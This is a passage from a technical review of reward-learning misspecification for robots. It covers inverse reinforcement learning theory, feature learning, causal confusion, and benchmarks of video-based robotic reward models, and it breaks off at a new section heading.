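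The analyses also differ in what they assume the robot can know. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity created by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate's results about discounting and dynamics depend on that ambiguity. In a gridworld where the only unknown is the value of the goal, for example, shaping cannot make the reward ambiguous. This difference is why Hong and colleagues can prove that a slightly wrong discount factor does limited harm, while Skalse and Abate prove that it removes every exact guarantee.

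Skalse and Abate had already suggested that their negative results could disappear if the engineer knew enough about the reward. For example, a wrong discount factor is harmless if only one transition in the task has a reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Exact equivalence is an all-or-nothing standard, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced it with a distance. They didn't use the distance between parameters because it can be misleadingly large or small. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far without changing how it ranks policies. A reward that is tiny everywhere is close to its negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether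 log-concavity normally holds.

Their distance, called STARC, takes three steps to compute:

1. For each reward, find the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Rescale both results to length 1.
3. Take half the distance between them.

The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, which means they are roughly unrelated. The distance also limits how badly a robot can do by maximising one reward when the other is true. This limit is a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, so if the distance is small, the robot's loss is only a small part of that gap.

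The standard models still fail under the new measure. Skalse and Abate proved that if a human model is continuous, as the Boltzmann-rational one is, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can move the inferred reward to the opposite of the true one. For example, the robot's reward with $w$ = 1.95 has a STARC distance of 1 from the owner's true reward with $w$ = 2.05, because there are only two routes and the robot ranks them in the wrong order. The robot loses the full difference in value between the routes, but that difference is only 0.05 points.

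Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't exclude such cases, because it doesn't rule out people who care very little about anything. Shaping can add large gains and losses that cancel, so a person can have big rewards and still be almost indifferent between policies.

Their results about discounting and dynamics are harder to dismiss, since they don't depend on people being indifferent. A wrong $\beta$ remains harmless, but if the robot's discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about what an arbitrary reward would achieve.

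The cup's stop at the shelf shows how a small error in the discount factor can lead to a wrong reward. The owner has $\gamma$ = 0.9, and values the straight trip to the desk at 4 and the trip via the shelf at 4.4. Suppose the robot assumes $\gamma$ = 0.91. One reward that fits the owner's behaviour under this assumption gives 4 for going straight, −50 for stopping at the shelf and 59.8 for continuing to the desk, because −50 + 0.91 × 59.8 ≈ 4.4. If an engineer later corrects the discount factor to 0.9 but keeps this reward, the shelf trip is worth only 3.8, and the robot goes straight to the desk. With 0.91, the robot would still have chosen the shelf trip, as the owner prefers, because the error in the reward would have offset the error in the discount factor.

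This is a strange reward to infer. If the robot keeps the value of the straight trip at 4, it gets the route wrong only if it penalises the shelf stop by more than 32 points, even though the two routes differ by only 0.4. Halving the error in the discount factor roughly doubles the required penalty. A robot that gave the shelf its true reward of −1 would still choose correctly after the correction.

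A wrong model of the dynamics causes the same kind of problem. On a slippery grid like one in Skalse and Abate's paper, a step to the right goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for any movement to the right, while another takes away 1 for moving straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step, so they fit the same behaviour. If the floor stops being slippery, going right is better under the first reward, but going left is better under the second. When the error in the probabilities is small, a counterexample again needs extreme rewards. For an action with two possible outcomes and an error of 0.01 in their probabilities, the gap between the outcomes' rewards must change by 100 points to change the action's average reward by 1.

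So these theorems are about the worst case, which a robot with sensible expectations about the reward may rarely meet. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest restricting the rewards the robot considers, which helps only if the true reward is still among them. They also show how to extend their definition to rewards that are merely likely. They still conclude that researchers should use IRL cautiously when trying to learn what people want, and should examine the inferred rewards carefully.

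### Unknown environments

Neither analysis limits how badly the robot might perform in an environment not specified in advance. Skalse and Abate's guarantees hold only for the original dynamics and discount factor. Hong and colleagues chose to measure distance between parameters because some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards. Suppose a robot has inferred $w$ = 2.9 when the truth is 3. This makes no difference on the original table. But if a new job requires either 100 passes over the laptop or a detour of 295 s, the robot scores the passes at −290 and chooses them. The owner scores them at −300, so the choice loses 5 points. Increasing both the passes and the detour in proportion could make the loss arbitrarily large.

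An engineer who knows which environments the robot will face can do better. Villin and colleagues extend their limit on the robot's loss to cases where the human model is wrong, such as when $\beta$ is incorrect. The limit then grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of the behaviour the model predicts, so a slightly wrong model adds only a small loss. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already knows.

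## Preferences the robot has no features for

Suppose the cup robot can measure time but has no feature for the laptop. It can only represent rewards of the form −$u$ × (seconds taken). The owner takes the long route 73% of the time, so the log odds of that choice are about 1. In the robot's model, with $\beta$ = 1, the log odds equal −2$u$, because the long route takes 2 s longer. The robot therefore infers a time weight of $u$ = −0.5, as if the owner valued each extra second at half a point.

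The human model is correct, because the owner really is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta$ = 1, but no reward the robot can represent matches what the owner wants. Researchers call this error hypothesis-space misspecification, where the hypothesis space is the set of rewards a robot can represent. The robot predicts the owner's choices perfectly on the original table, but it would also prefer a 9 s route that passes over the laptop to the 6 s route that avoids it, scoring them 4.5 and 3 points. Watching the owner for longer would only make it more certain that $u$ is −0.5.

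### Noticing that no reward fits

An engineer could fix $u$ at 1 to rule out owners who enjoy delay. The long route then seems 2 points worse than the short one, and an owner with $\beta$ = 1 should take the long route only 12% of the time. The robot's best remaining explanation is that the owner chooses at random.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this as a warning sign. (Bobu also led the study of near-identical routes.) Their robot estimates $\beta$ together with the reward weights $\theta$, and a low $\beta$ indicates that its features can't explain what the person did. After a demonstration $\xi$, the robot updates its belief $b$ with Bayes' theorem:

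$$b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(\xi \mid \theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

Here $P$ is the Boltzmann-rational probability. Suppose the robot initially considers $\beta$ = 0 and $\beta$ = 1 equally likely. A trip by the long route has a probability of 50% if $\beta$ = 0 and 12% if $\beta$ = 1, so one trip moves the odds to 4.2 to 1 in favour of $\beta$ = 0, and three trips move them to 74 to 1. At $\beta$ = 0 every reward predicts the same behaviour, so the trips don't change the robot's beliefs about the weights. The overall size of $\theta$ has to stay fixed, since otherwise halving the weights and doubling $\beta$ would give identical predictions.

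In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and a high $\beta$ from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it assigned about equal probability to all the weights and inferred a very low $\beta$.

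The method failed when the person was in a different position. Some paths that kept clear of the person's body then kept clear of the laptop too, so the robot concluded with high confidence that the person was avoiding the laptop.

### Learning less from a push

The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. The robot works out how the push would change the feature totals of its planned path.
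2. It finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount.
3. It estimates $\beta$ from the effort the person seems to have wasted:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u_H^*\|^2)}$$

4. It converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that its features explain the push, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
5. It makes the usual change to its weights, multiplied by $p$.

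In the formula, $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features as much, $k$ is the number of dimensions a push has, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and the owner twists the cup upright, which happens to lower the arm a little. If the owner pushed with a strength of 5, but a push of strength 1 straight down would have lowered the arm as much, the difference in the denominator is $5^2 - 1^2 = 24$. If the owner had instead pushed almost straight down, so that the smallest sufficient push had a strength of 4.9, the difference would be about 1 and $\hat\beta$ about 24 times higher. Because $\hat\beta$ is low for the twist, the robot learns little from it, whereas the standard method would conclude that the owner wants the cup lower.

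In the user study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. Each person tried the new method and the standard one, both with and without the relevant feature in the robot's reward. When the feature was missing, the new method kept the robot's path significantly closer to the one people were trying to teach, and its reward weights changed less. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference, though a study of this size could have missed a small one.

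Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them better or completed the task better. This makes sense, since ignoring a push does no harm but doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

A low $\hat\beta$ is also ambiguous, because it may mean either that a feature is missing or that the person isn't Boltzmann-rational, and the method can't distinguish the two. A high $\hat\beta$ can be misleading too. If the engineer hadn't ruled out negative values of $u$, the cup robot would have explained the owner's trips perfectly and detected no problem. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem, because the more rewards a robot can represent, the more likely it is that a wrong one will fit. They propose collecting more varied data. For example, at a table with no laptop, the owner would usually take the short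 route, which an owner who liked delay wouldn't do.

### Teaching the missing feature

If the robot ignores a push, the owner will have to push it again next time. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead asks the person for feature traces when $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold. These are short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from the laptop, the owner holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the gap, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

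The robot assumes that the feature falls steadily from about 1 at the start of each trace to about 0 at the end. A trace with 21 recorded positions gives 210 pairs in which the earlier position should have the higher value. Ten such traces give 2,100 of these pairs, plus 90 pairs of starts or ends that should have similar values. A small neural network learns the feature from all these pairs, using the same logistic formula as for comparisons between clips, so an unsteady hand has little effect on the result. The robot then adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero and uses the push it couldn't explain to update that weight.

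In experiments with a physical arm and a user study in simulation, this method needed much less human input than training a neural network to learn a reward from demonstrations, and its rewards generalised better. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), had people teach each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task, and participants found this intuitive. The approach requires the person to know which feature the robot is missing and be able to show it. Distance from an object is easy to show, but slowing down near objects may be harder.

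### When a network learns the wrong feature

To avoid leaving out a feature, an engineer could give a neural network every available measurement and let it learn the reward directly, but extra measurements can make learning harder. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to learn even a single feature from positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data, so they used only one of the two at a time.

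Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem systematically. A model suffers from causal confusion when it relies on a measurement that merely correlates with what matters. The main experiments used three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues did the following:

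1. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then mixed in random actions to produce 324 trajectories ranging from expert to completely random.
2. They compared every pair by true return, which gave 52,326 comparisons without any mistakes.
3. They trained a network to predict these comparisons and tested it on 1,770 pairs of new trajectories.
4. They trained a policy on the network's reward and measured how often it succeeded.

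| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failures. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the unsuccessful policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, the scores were 277 and 124.

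Nearly all of the feeding robot's training trajectories approach the mouth from the front, where a network can't easily distinguish the distance to the mouth from a signed gap that is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Suppose the network learns a reward equal to the negative of the signed gap. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores −10 and a spoon at the mouth scores 0, which is the right order, but a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth scores +10. The reward the robot actually learned did encourage it to move the spoon behind the person's head.

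In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The policy then folded the arm and spun it far faster than in the training data, so even the small weight produced a large score. The test pairs came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training pairs, so they couldn't reveal either mistake.

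### What made causal confusion worse

Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, because the gap between spoon and mouth is relevant and the network had used it wrongly.

Tien and colleagues also simulated people who made Boltzmann-rational errors in fewer than 3% of their answers, and others who skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad. Networks trained on either set of answers predicted new comparisons at least as well as those trained on perfect answers, but led to far worse policies.

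Hiding a relevant feature was especially harmful. In one version of the feeding task, a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network could observe the food and 4.0% when it couldn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed only to learn the reward.

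More data and larger networks didn't reliably help. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. In one test, a larger network's reward matched the true reward better on the training data but worse in the situations the trained policy reached. Scratching improved greatly only when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. This supports the case for teaching features explicitly.

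These were small networks trained from scratch on simulated answers collected in a single batch. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that now score robot video, though those models can miss constraints too. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. Tien and colleagues had suggested identifying irrelevant features and choosing questions during learning, and later work found that both can help.

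### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

A robot can have a feature for everything the owner cares about and still learn the wrong weights, because people rarely attend to everything at once. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, used demonstrations to form an initial belief about the reward and then refined it by asking people to compare trajectories. If the owner concentrates on keeping the cup upright during a demonstration and carelessly carries it over the laptop, the robot will start out fairly sure that $w$ is near zero and will have to use its first questions to correct that.

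Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, discard the unreliable part of this belief before the robot asks anything. The robot uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to identify neglected features, and a language model to identify irrelevant ones. It then edits its belief about each weight:

- If the demonstrations taught the feature well, the robot keeps what it learned.
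- If they neglected the feature, the robot starts again with no opinion about its weight.
- If the feature is irrelevant, the robot assumes that its weight is close to zero.

Next, the robot picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should tell it most about the weights $w$. The expected information is

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the robot thinks the laptop weight is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and $\beta$ = 1. If it asks about the usual two routes, the owner will prefer the long one with probability 12% in the first case and 88% in the second. The robot can't predict the answer at all, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If it knew the weight, 0.53 bits would remain because the owner makes mistakes, so the question is worth 0.47 bits. A comparison between two routes that both avoid the laptop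 is worth nothing. After the edits, most of the robot's uncertainty is about the neglected features, so this rule tends to choose pairs that differ in them.

A simulated robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup past a laptop, with one or two of the four relevant features neglected. Merker and colleagues scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest. Averaged over 20 set-ups, the edited belief beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in a single set-up was 30.8%, after four questions. Editing only the irrelevant features improved the score less, so discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about the neglected features produced much of the gain.

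The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, the edited belief and this explanation each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and the combination worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but people didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Similarly, when only one feature was neglected in the simulations, the benefit of explanations peaked early and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the rest.

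The study didn't test whether the robot can recognize what it doesn't know, because the researchers told it which features the demonstrations had neglected. They also assigned participants their preferences. In simulation, the robot sometimes classified a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded good information.

The method also needs a list of candidate features. If the owner minds the cup passing over a pile of letters and the list doesn't include letters, none of the robot's questions will be about them. Even a listed feature can be overlooked, because the language model rates relevance by what a typical person would consider necessary. If this owner has an unusual reason to keep the cup away from an apple, the robot will still start with a weight near zero for the apple. If it then asks the owner to focus on the laptop, it will treat the answer as unaffected by the apple.

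## Reward models trained on robot video

A robotic reward model is a network that takes a video of a robot and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the desk", and returns a score. The same network can score any task that someone can film and describe. It is meant to save the robot's owner work. If the robot inferred a separate reward for each task, the owner would have to demonstrate or correct each one, whether it was carrying a cup, opening a drawer or folding a towel.

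Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, review 114 such methods. Some judge whether the task is finished. Others estimate how far along it is, how much time or reward remains, or which of two attempts is better. Several combine these.

The instruction replaces most of what the robot would otherwise have learned about its owner. "Put the cup on the desk" doesn't specify $w$, so a video gets the same score whether the owner's $w$ is 3 or 30. Owners can add "without passing over the laptop", but this helps only if the network checks for it.

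Reward models trained on robot video still depend on a model of humans, because someone has to decide what score each training video deserves. That decision usually rests on an assumption about the people who made the demonstrations.

### Four training signals

ReWiND learns progress from elapsed time. In a demonstration with $T$ frames, frame $t$ should score $t/T$. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write the quantity that training minimises as

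$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(r_t - \tfrac{t}{T}\big)^2 + \big(r_t^-\big)^2\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the network's score for frame $t$ of a real demonstration and $r_t^-$ its score for frame $t$ of an artificial failure, which should be 0. The artificial failures are altered demonstrations, such as videos played backwards.

This approach assumes that demonstrators make progress at a constant rate, so every frame is better than the one before. The target is therefore 0.5 halfway through the owner's 6 s trip, even if the owner spent the first three seconds on the phone. A demonstration of the short route over the laptop also ends with a target of 1. Liang and colleagues add that real failures don't look like rewound successes, since a dropped object falls while the video runs forwards.

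GVL needs no training on robot data. It shuffles the frames of a video and gives them to an existing vision-language model, with the first frame marked as 0% complete. The model estimates the percentage completed in each remaining frame. Without the shuffling, the model could produce plausible estimates by counting upwards. GVL assumes that the estimates of a model trained mostly on material from the internet match the owner's judgment of completion, and that progress is visible in individual frames.

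RoboReward grades a whole video from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, took most of its training videos from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. They gave every demonstration a 5 and then made failures from the same videos in two ways:

- They changed the instruction. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, the video shows partial progress, and if it is to clean the pot, the video shows a failure. Language models wrote the new instructions and checked the grades.
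- They cut the video short and kept the instruction, so that the robot appears to stop partway.

Lee and colleagues also included human-scored videos of robots succeeding and failing on their own. For the demonstrations, the assumption about people is that everyone did exactly what the instruction asked. The grading rules for the artificial failures consider only the final state, so a cup that crosses the laptop without spilling and reaches the desk would get a 5.

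Robometer predicts progress and success for each frame, and the probability that one video is better than another. Its training labels come from timestamps, known outcomes and automatically generated comparisons. The training data consists of more than a million trajectories, some of them failed or clumsy, from 21 robot platforms. The comparison output resembles the earlier models of how people choose between clips, except that an automatic rule makes the choices it is trained on. Training on these comparisons assumes that the rule picks the video a person would have picked, and the progress labels also treat time as progress.

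### Do the scores agree with people?

Tian and colleagues compared three models' judgements with human ones from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites test robot policies. An evaluator chooses a task, runs several policies from similar starting positions without knowing which is which, and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. The three models were ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model trained further to predict progress. Tian and colleagues counted how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator.

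The models agreed with the evaluators on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. It was 52–62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, where guessing would give 50%.

In a test on their own robot, Tian and colleagues used the instruction to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, yet all three models gave high scores that kept rising through the collision, even though the instruction had said to avoid it. In another video, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some beside it, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

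Tian and colleagues computed each model's ranking by adding up its scores over all the frames, which favours long videos. A perfect version of ReWiND would give a 40-frame success a total of 20.5, but a failed attempt that hovers around 0.5 for 60 frames would get 30. If the attempts differed much in length, this method could have caused some of the disagreement. The method can't explain the collision or the spilled nuts, where the scores of individual frames rose at the wrong moment.

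### Adding failures to the data

Tian and colleagues blame the lack of failures in robot data. People mostly record demonstrations in order to train policies that imitate them, so they discard the bad ones. To test this explanation, Tian and colleagues added examples of failures to GVL's prompt, which requires no retraining. They tried three kinds:

- Written summaries of what evaluators had complained about made little or no difference.
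- Summaries together with images from real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where the robot might grasp the wrong object or miss it completely. They weren't enough for the hardest tasks.
- Adding a score for every frame of the failure improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one video, a robot dropped a wiper, and only this version sharply lowered its score at that moment.

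RoboArena has no frame-by-frame scores, so Tian and colleagues had to construct them. They ran GVL ten times on a pair of videos, kept the scores that ranked the two videos in the same order as the evaluator had, and used the worse video's scores as the example.

These results support collecting examples of failures, but the examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the results don't show that failures from one task help with another. A 10% improvement would still leave agreement on tool use at roughly 70% or below.

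One objection is that vision-language models have already seen many accidents in internet videos. Tian and colleagues reply that these videos rarely show robots and don't come with a person's judgement of how bad each mistake was. Another objection is that cameras can't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues answer that people can judge these attempts accurately without feeling the forces involved.

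Artificial failures are much easier to produce than real ones, and RoboReward's results show both their value and limits. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 videos whose grades a person had checked. Each model's score is its average grading error, so lower is better. The errors below are for the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, trained on different mixtures of data.

| Training data | Average over all sources | RoboArena videos only |
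|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures greatly reduced the average error across 23 sources. In every source except RoboArena, however, the test failures were also artificial and made in the same way as those used for training. On RoboArena, where the failures happened naturally, training on artificial ones made practically no difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general model needs the wider variety of scenes and robots that artificial failures provide. That may be right, but the test can't separate this benefit from the advantage of training on the same kind of failure.

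The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error of all 22 models, at 0.665, slightly ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The same network without the extra training had an error of 0.892. The trained model's error varied a lot between sources, from 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos to 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel, which is poor on a five-point scale.

### Judging finished attempts

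Liang and colleagues built a harder test, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures happened naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned the marks into a score over time that falls when the robot loses progress. Four groups of videos separate success from things that usually accompany it:

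- In the first group, the robot makes the right motion without the right effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- The second has successful movements with the wrong object or destination.
- In the third, the robot achieves something and then undoes it.
- The last group has camera views that don't show enough to judge the task.

The test covered 27 evaluators: 19 specialised ones, seven general vision-language models, and a model that gives probabilities for fixed answers. They included Robometer, GVL and the smaller RoboReward, but not ReWiND.

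The best evaluators were good at judging whole attempts. For each of 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. This was true in 85% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model, and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, the best specialised model, compared with 44% for a random choice. They also used each model to rank all the attempts and kept the top tenth. All of the attempts selected with Robometer were fully complete, as were 93% of those selected with RoboReward, compared with 47% for a random selection.

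Other evaluators gave failed attempts high scores much more often. Liang and colleagues took 34 failures from the first two groups and measured what share scored at least as high as a typical completed attempt at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B.

### Why correlation with elapsed time misleads

Researchers often evaluate a reward model by how closely its scores follow the order of the frames in a successful video. A good model should do well on this test, but so should one that only tracks elapsed time. Liang and colleagues included a control that ignores the video and returns the fraction of time elapsed. Its correlation with elapsed time was 1.000, higher than any real evaluator's, although it can't tell a success from a failure.

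The table compares this control with six evaluators. The ranking column measures how well final scores order the attempts at each task by completeness, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. The last two columns cover setbacks, which are moments when the annotators' score falls. The first shows how many setbacks the evaluator detected, and the second shows how many of the setbacks it predicted were real.

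| Evaluator | Correlation with elapsed time | Ranking of attempts | Setbacks detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0% | None predicted |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video at once | 0.898 | 0.695 | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward, smaller version | 0.807 | 0.314 | 4% | 21% |
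| GVL, using Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 42% | 17% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 27% | 28% |

RoboReward's scores closely tracked elapsed time, but it detected only 4% of setbacks. VLAC-Cut's scores tracked elapsed time less closely than those of any other evaluator in the table. It also detected setbacks more accurately than the other specialised evaluators, counting both missed setbacks and false alarms.

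The measure is limited because it shares the training's assumption that progress is proportional to elapsed time. ReWiND's target for each frame is the fraction of time elapsed, so comparing its scores with elapsed time shows whether it learned the target, but not whether the target was right. The assumption is reasonable for successful demonstrations, which researchers normally use for the check.

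Liang and colleagues also looked at 131 attempts in which progress reversed or the robot never finished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with real progress on most of these attempts. But for every evaluator, the two correlations differed by at most 0.05 on the median attempt.

### Detecting lost progress

No evaluator detected setbacks reliably. Liang and colleagues compared the scores at one-second intervals, and 1,702 of the 17,381 changes in real progress were falls. RoboReward left its score unchanged most of the time because its five grades are too coarse for small changes. The scores of most specialised evaluators fluctuated, and the median one predicted a fall a quarter of the time when the robot was making progress. General models that scored a whole video at once seldom predicted a fall and missed most of the real ones.

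When the general models compared two neighbouring frames instead, they usually detected more setbacks but also raised more false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36% of setbacks, up from 24%, but the share of its reported setbacks that were real dropped from 74% to 33%.

The labels may partly explain the low detection rate. About half of the setbacks mark the end of a failed attempt at a step. The labelling program gives temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. An evaluator that gives credit only for completed steps doesn't lower its score when an attempt fails, and the benchmark counts this as a missed setback.

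The clearest cases are those where the robot made progress and then lost it. In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators for this video. Five lowered their scores after the accident, but two ended with a higher score than before it. Across the benchmark, Robometer detected 55% of such losses and RoboReward detected none. Among evaluators with a single camera view, a version of Robo-Dopamine did best, at 68%. The benchmark's 66 losses came from only seven attempts, so these percentages are rough.

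Wrong placements were even harder to detect. The general models predicted a fall in reward much more often than usual after a robot dropped something, but hardly more often than usual after it put something in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction. The collision with the bowl fits this explanation, since the lid was moving towards the table as it should.

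### When the camera doesn't show enough

A camera on the robot's wrist may face the front of a drawer while the gripper puts a bottle opener inside. In one such attempt, which succeeded, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the wrist camera's video a final score of 0.04 and the video from a camera in front 1.00. Someone who sees only the 0.04 can't tell whether the robot failed or the camera missed the action.

None of the evaluators could report that a view was insufficient. Liang and colleagues tested them on 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task. When comparing pairs of frames, six of the seven general models still predicted progress 55–99% of the time. But the prompt required them to choose a direction even if the frames were ambiguous, so this is weak evidence of what they would do if they could decline to answer. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant.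 That seems sensible, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the robot was making progress out of sight.

More camera views can help a reward model. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine estimated changes in progress more accurately when they received all three views of an attempt. When the main view was poor, the other two made up for what it hid. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into a single image, didn't improve.

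### Training a real robot on the scores

Lee and colleagues also tested whether RoboReward's grades could replace a person's during reinforcement learning. The robot arm's starting policy rarely succeeded at moving a toy monkey onto a towel or opening a drawer. After each attempt, the arm received a single reward. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the larger RoboReward model gave a grade from 1 to 5. They also tried Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 vision-language model trained for robotics, as a source of rewards. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

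| Source of reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly improved the policy on both tasks. With so few trials, the person's advantage over RoboReward could be due to chance, even on the monkey task, with 15 successes to 10.

Some of Gemini's mistakes were obvious. It gave a 5 to an attempt in which the arm collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the failed drawer attempt, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. They suspect that when the model can't follow the details, it fills in what usually happens.

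More accurate grades also led to better policies in simulation. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on unfamiliar videos and the policy's final performance.

### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for filtering, such as picking the successful attempts out of thousands of recordings to use as training data. Robometer and RoboReward both did this well on natural failures. Choosing the best of several attempts also works with the strongest evaluators, though some evaluators were hardly better than chance.

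Both results concern whether the robot completed the task, not whether a person would like how it did so. This may be why Liang and colleagues' results look so much better than those of Tian and colleagues, whose evaluators could also mark down a rough or unsafe attempt. The models also differed, and picking out the top tenth of attempts is easier than ordering every pair. An owner who wants recordings in which the cup reached the desk can probably rely on a good evaluator. If the owner also wants to exclude recordings in which the cup passed over the laptop, someone should check that the evaluator detects them.

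The robot-arm results support training with a single grade at the end of a short task, at least on the two tasks tested, but not with a dense signal, meaning a reward at every moment. For most specialised evaluators, at least about four in five predicted falls were false alarms, so a robot would often lose reward while doing the right thing. It could also gain reward by putting things in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues argue that a score needs to be more accurate the harder a policy optimises it, because optimisation will lead the policy to cases where the score is wrong. Stopping a robot when something goes wrong also requires an evaluator that detects setbacks as they happen, and none of the 27 did so reliably.

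## From an error in the reward to an error in the policy

A wrong reward doesn't always lead to wrong behaviour. A robot that infers $w$ = 2.5 when the true value is 3 still carries the cup round the laptop, while one that infers 1 takes it over the keyboard. Policy regret measures the effect of such an error as the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy the robot learned.

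### A limit on the loss

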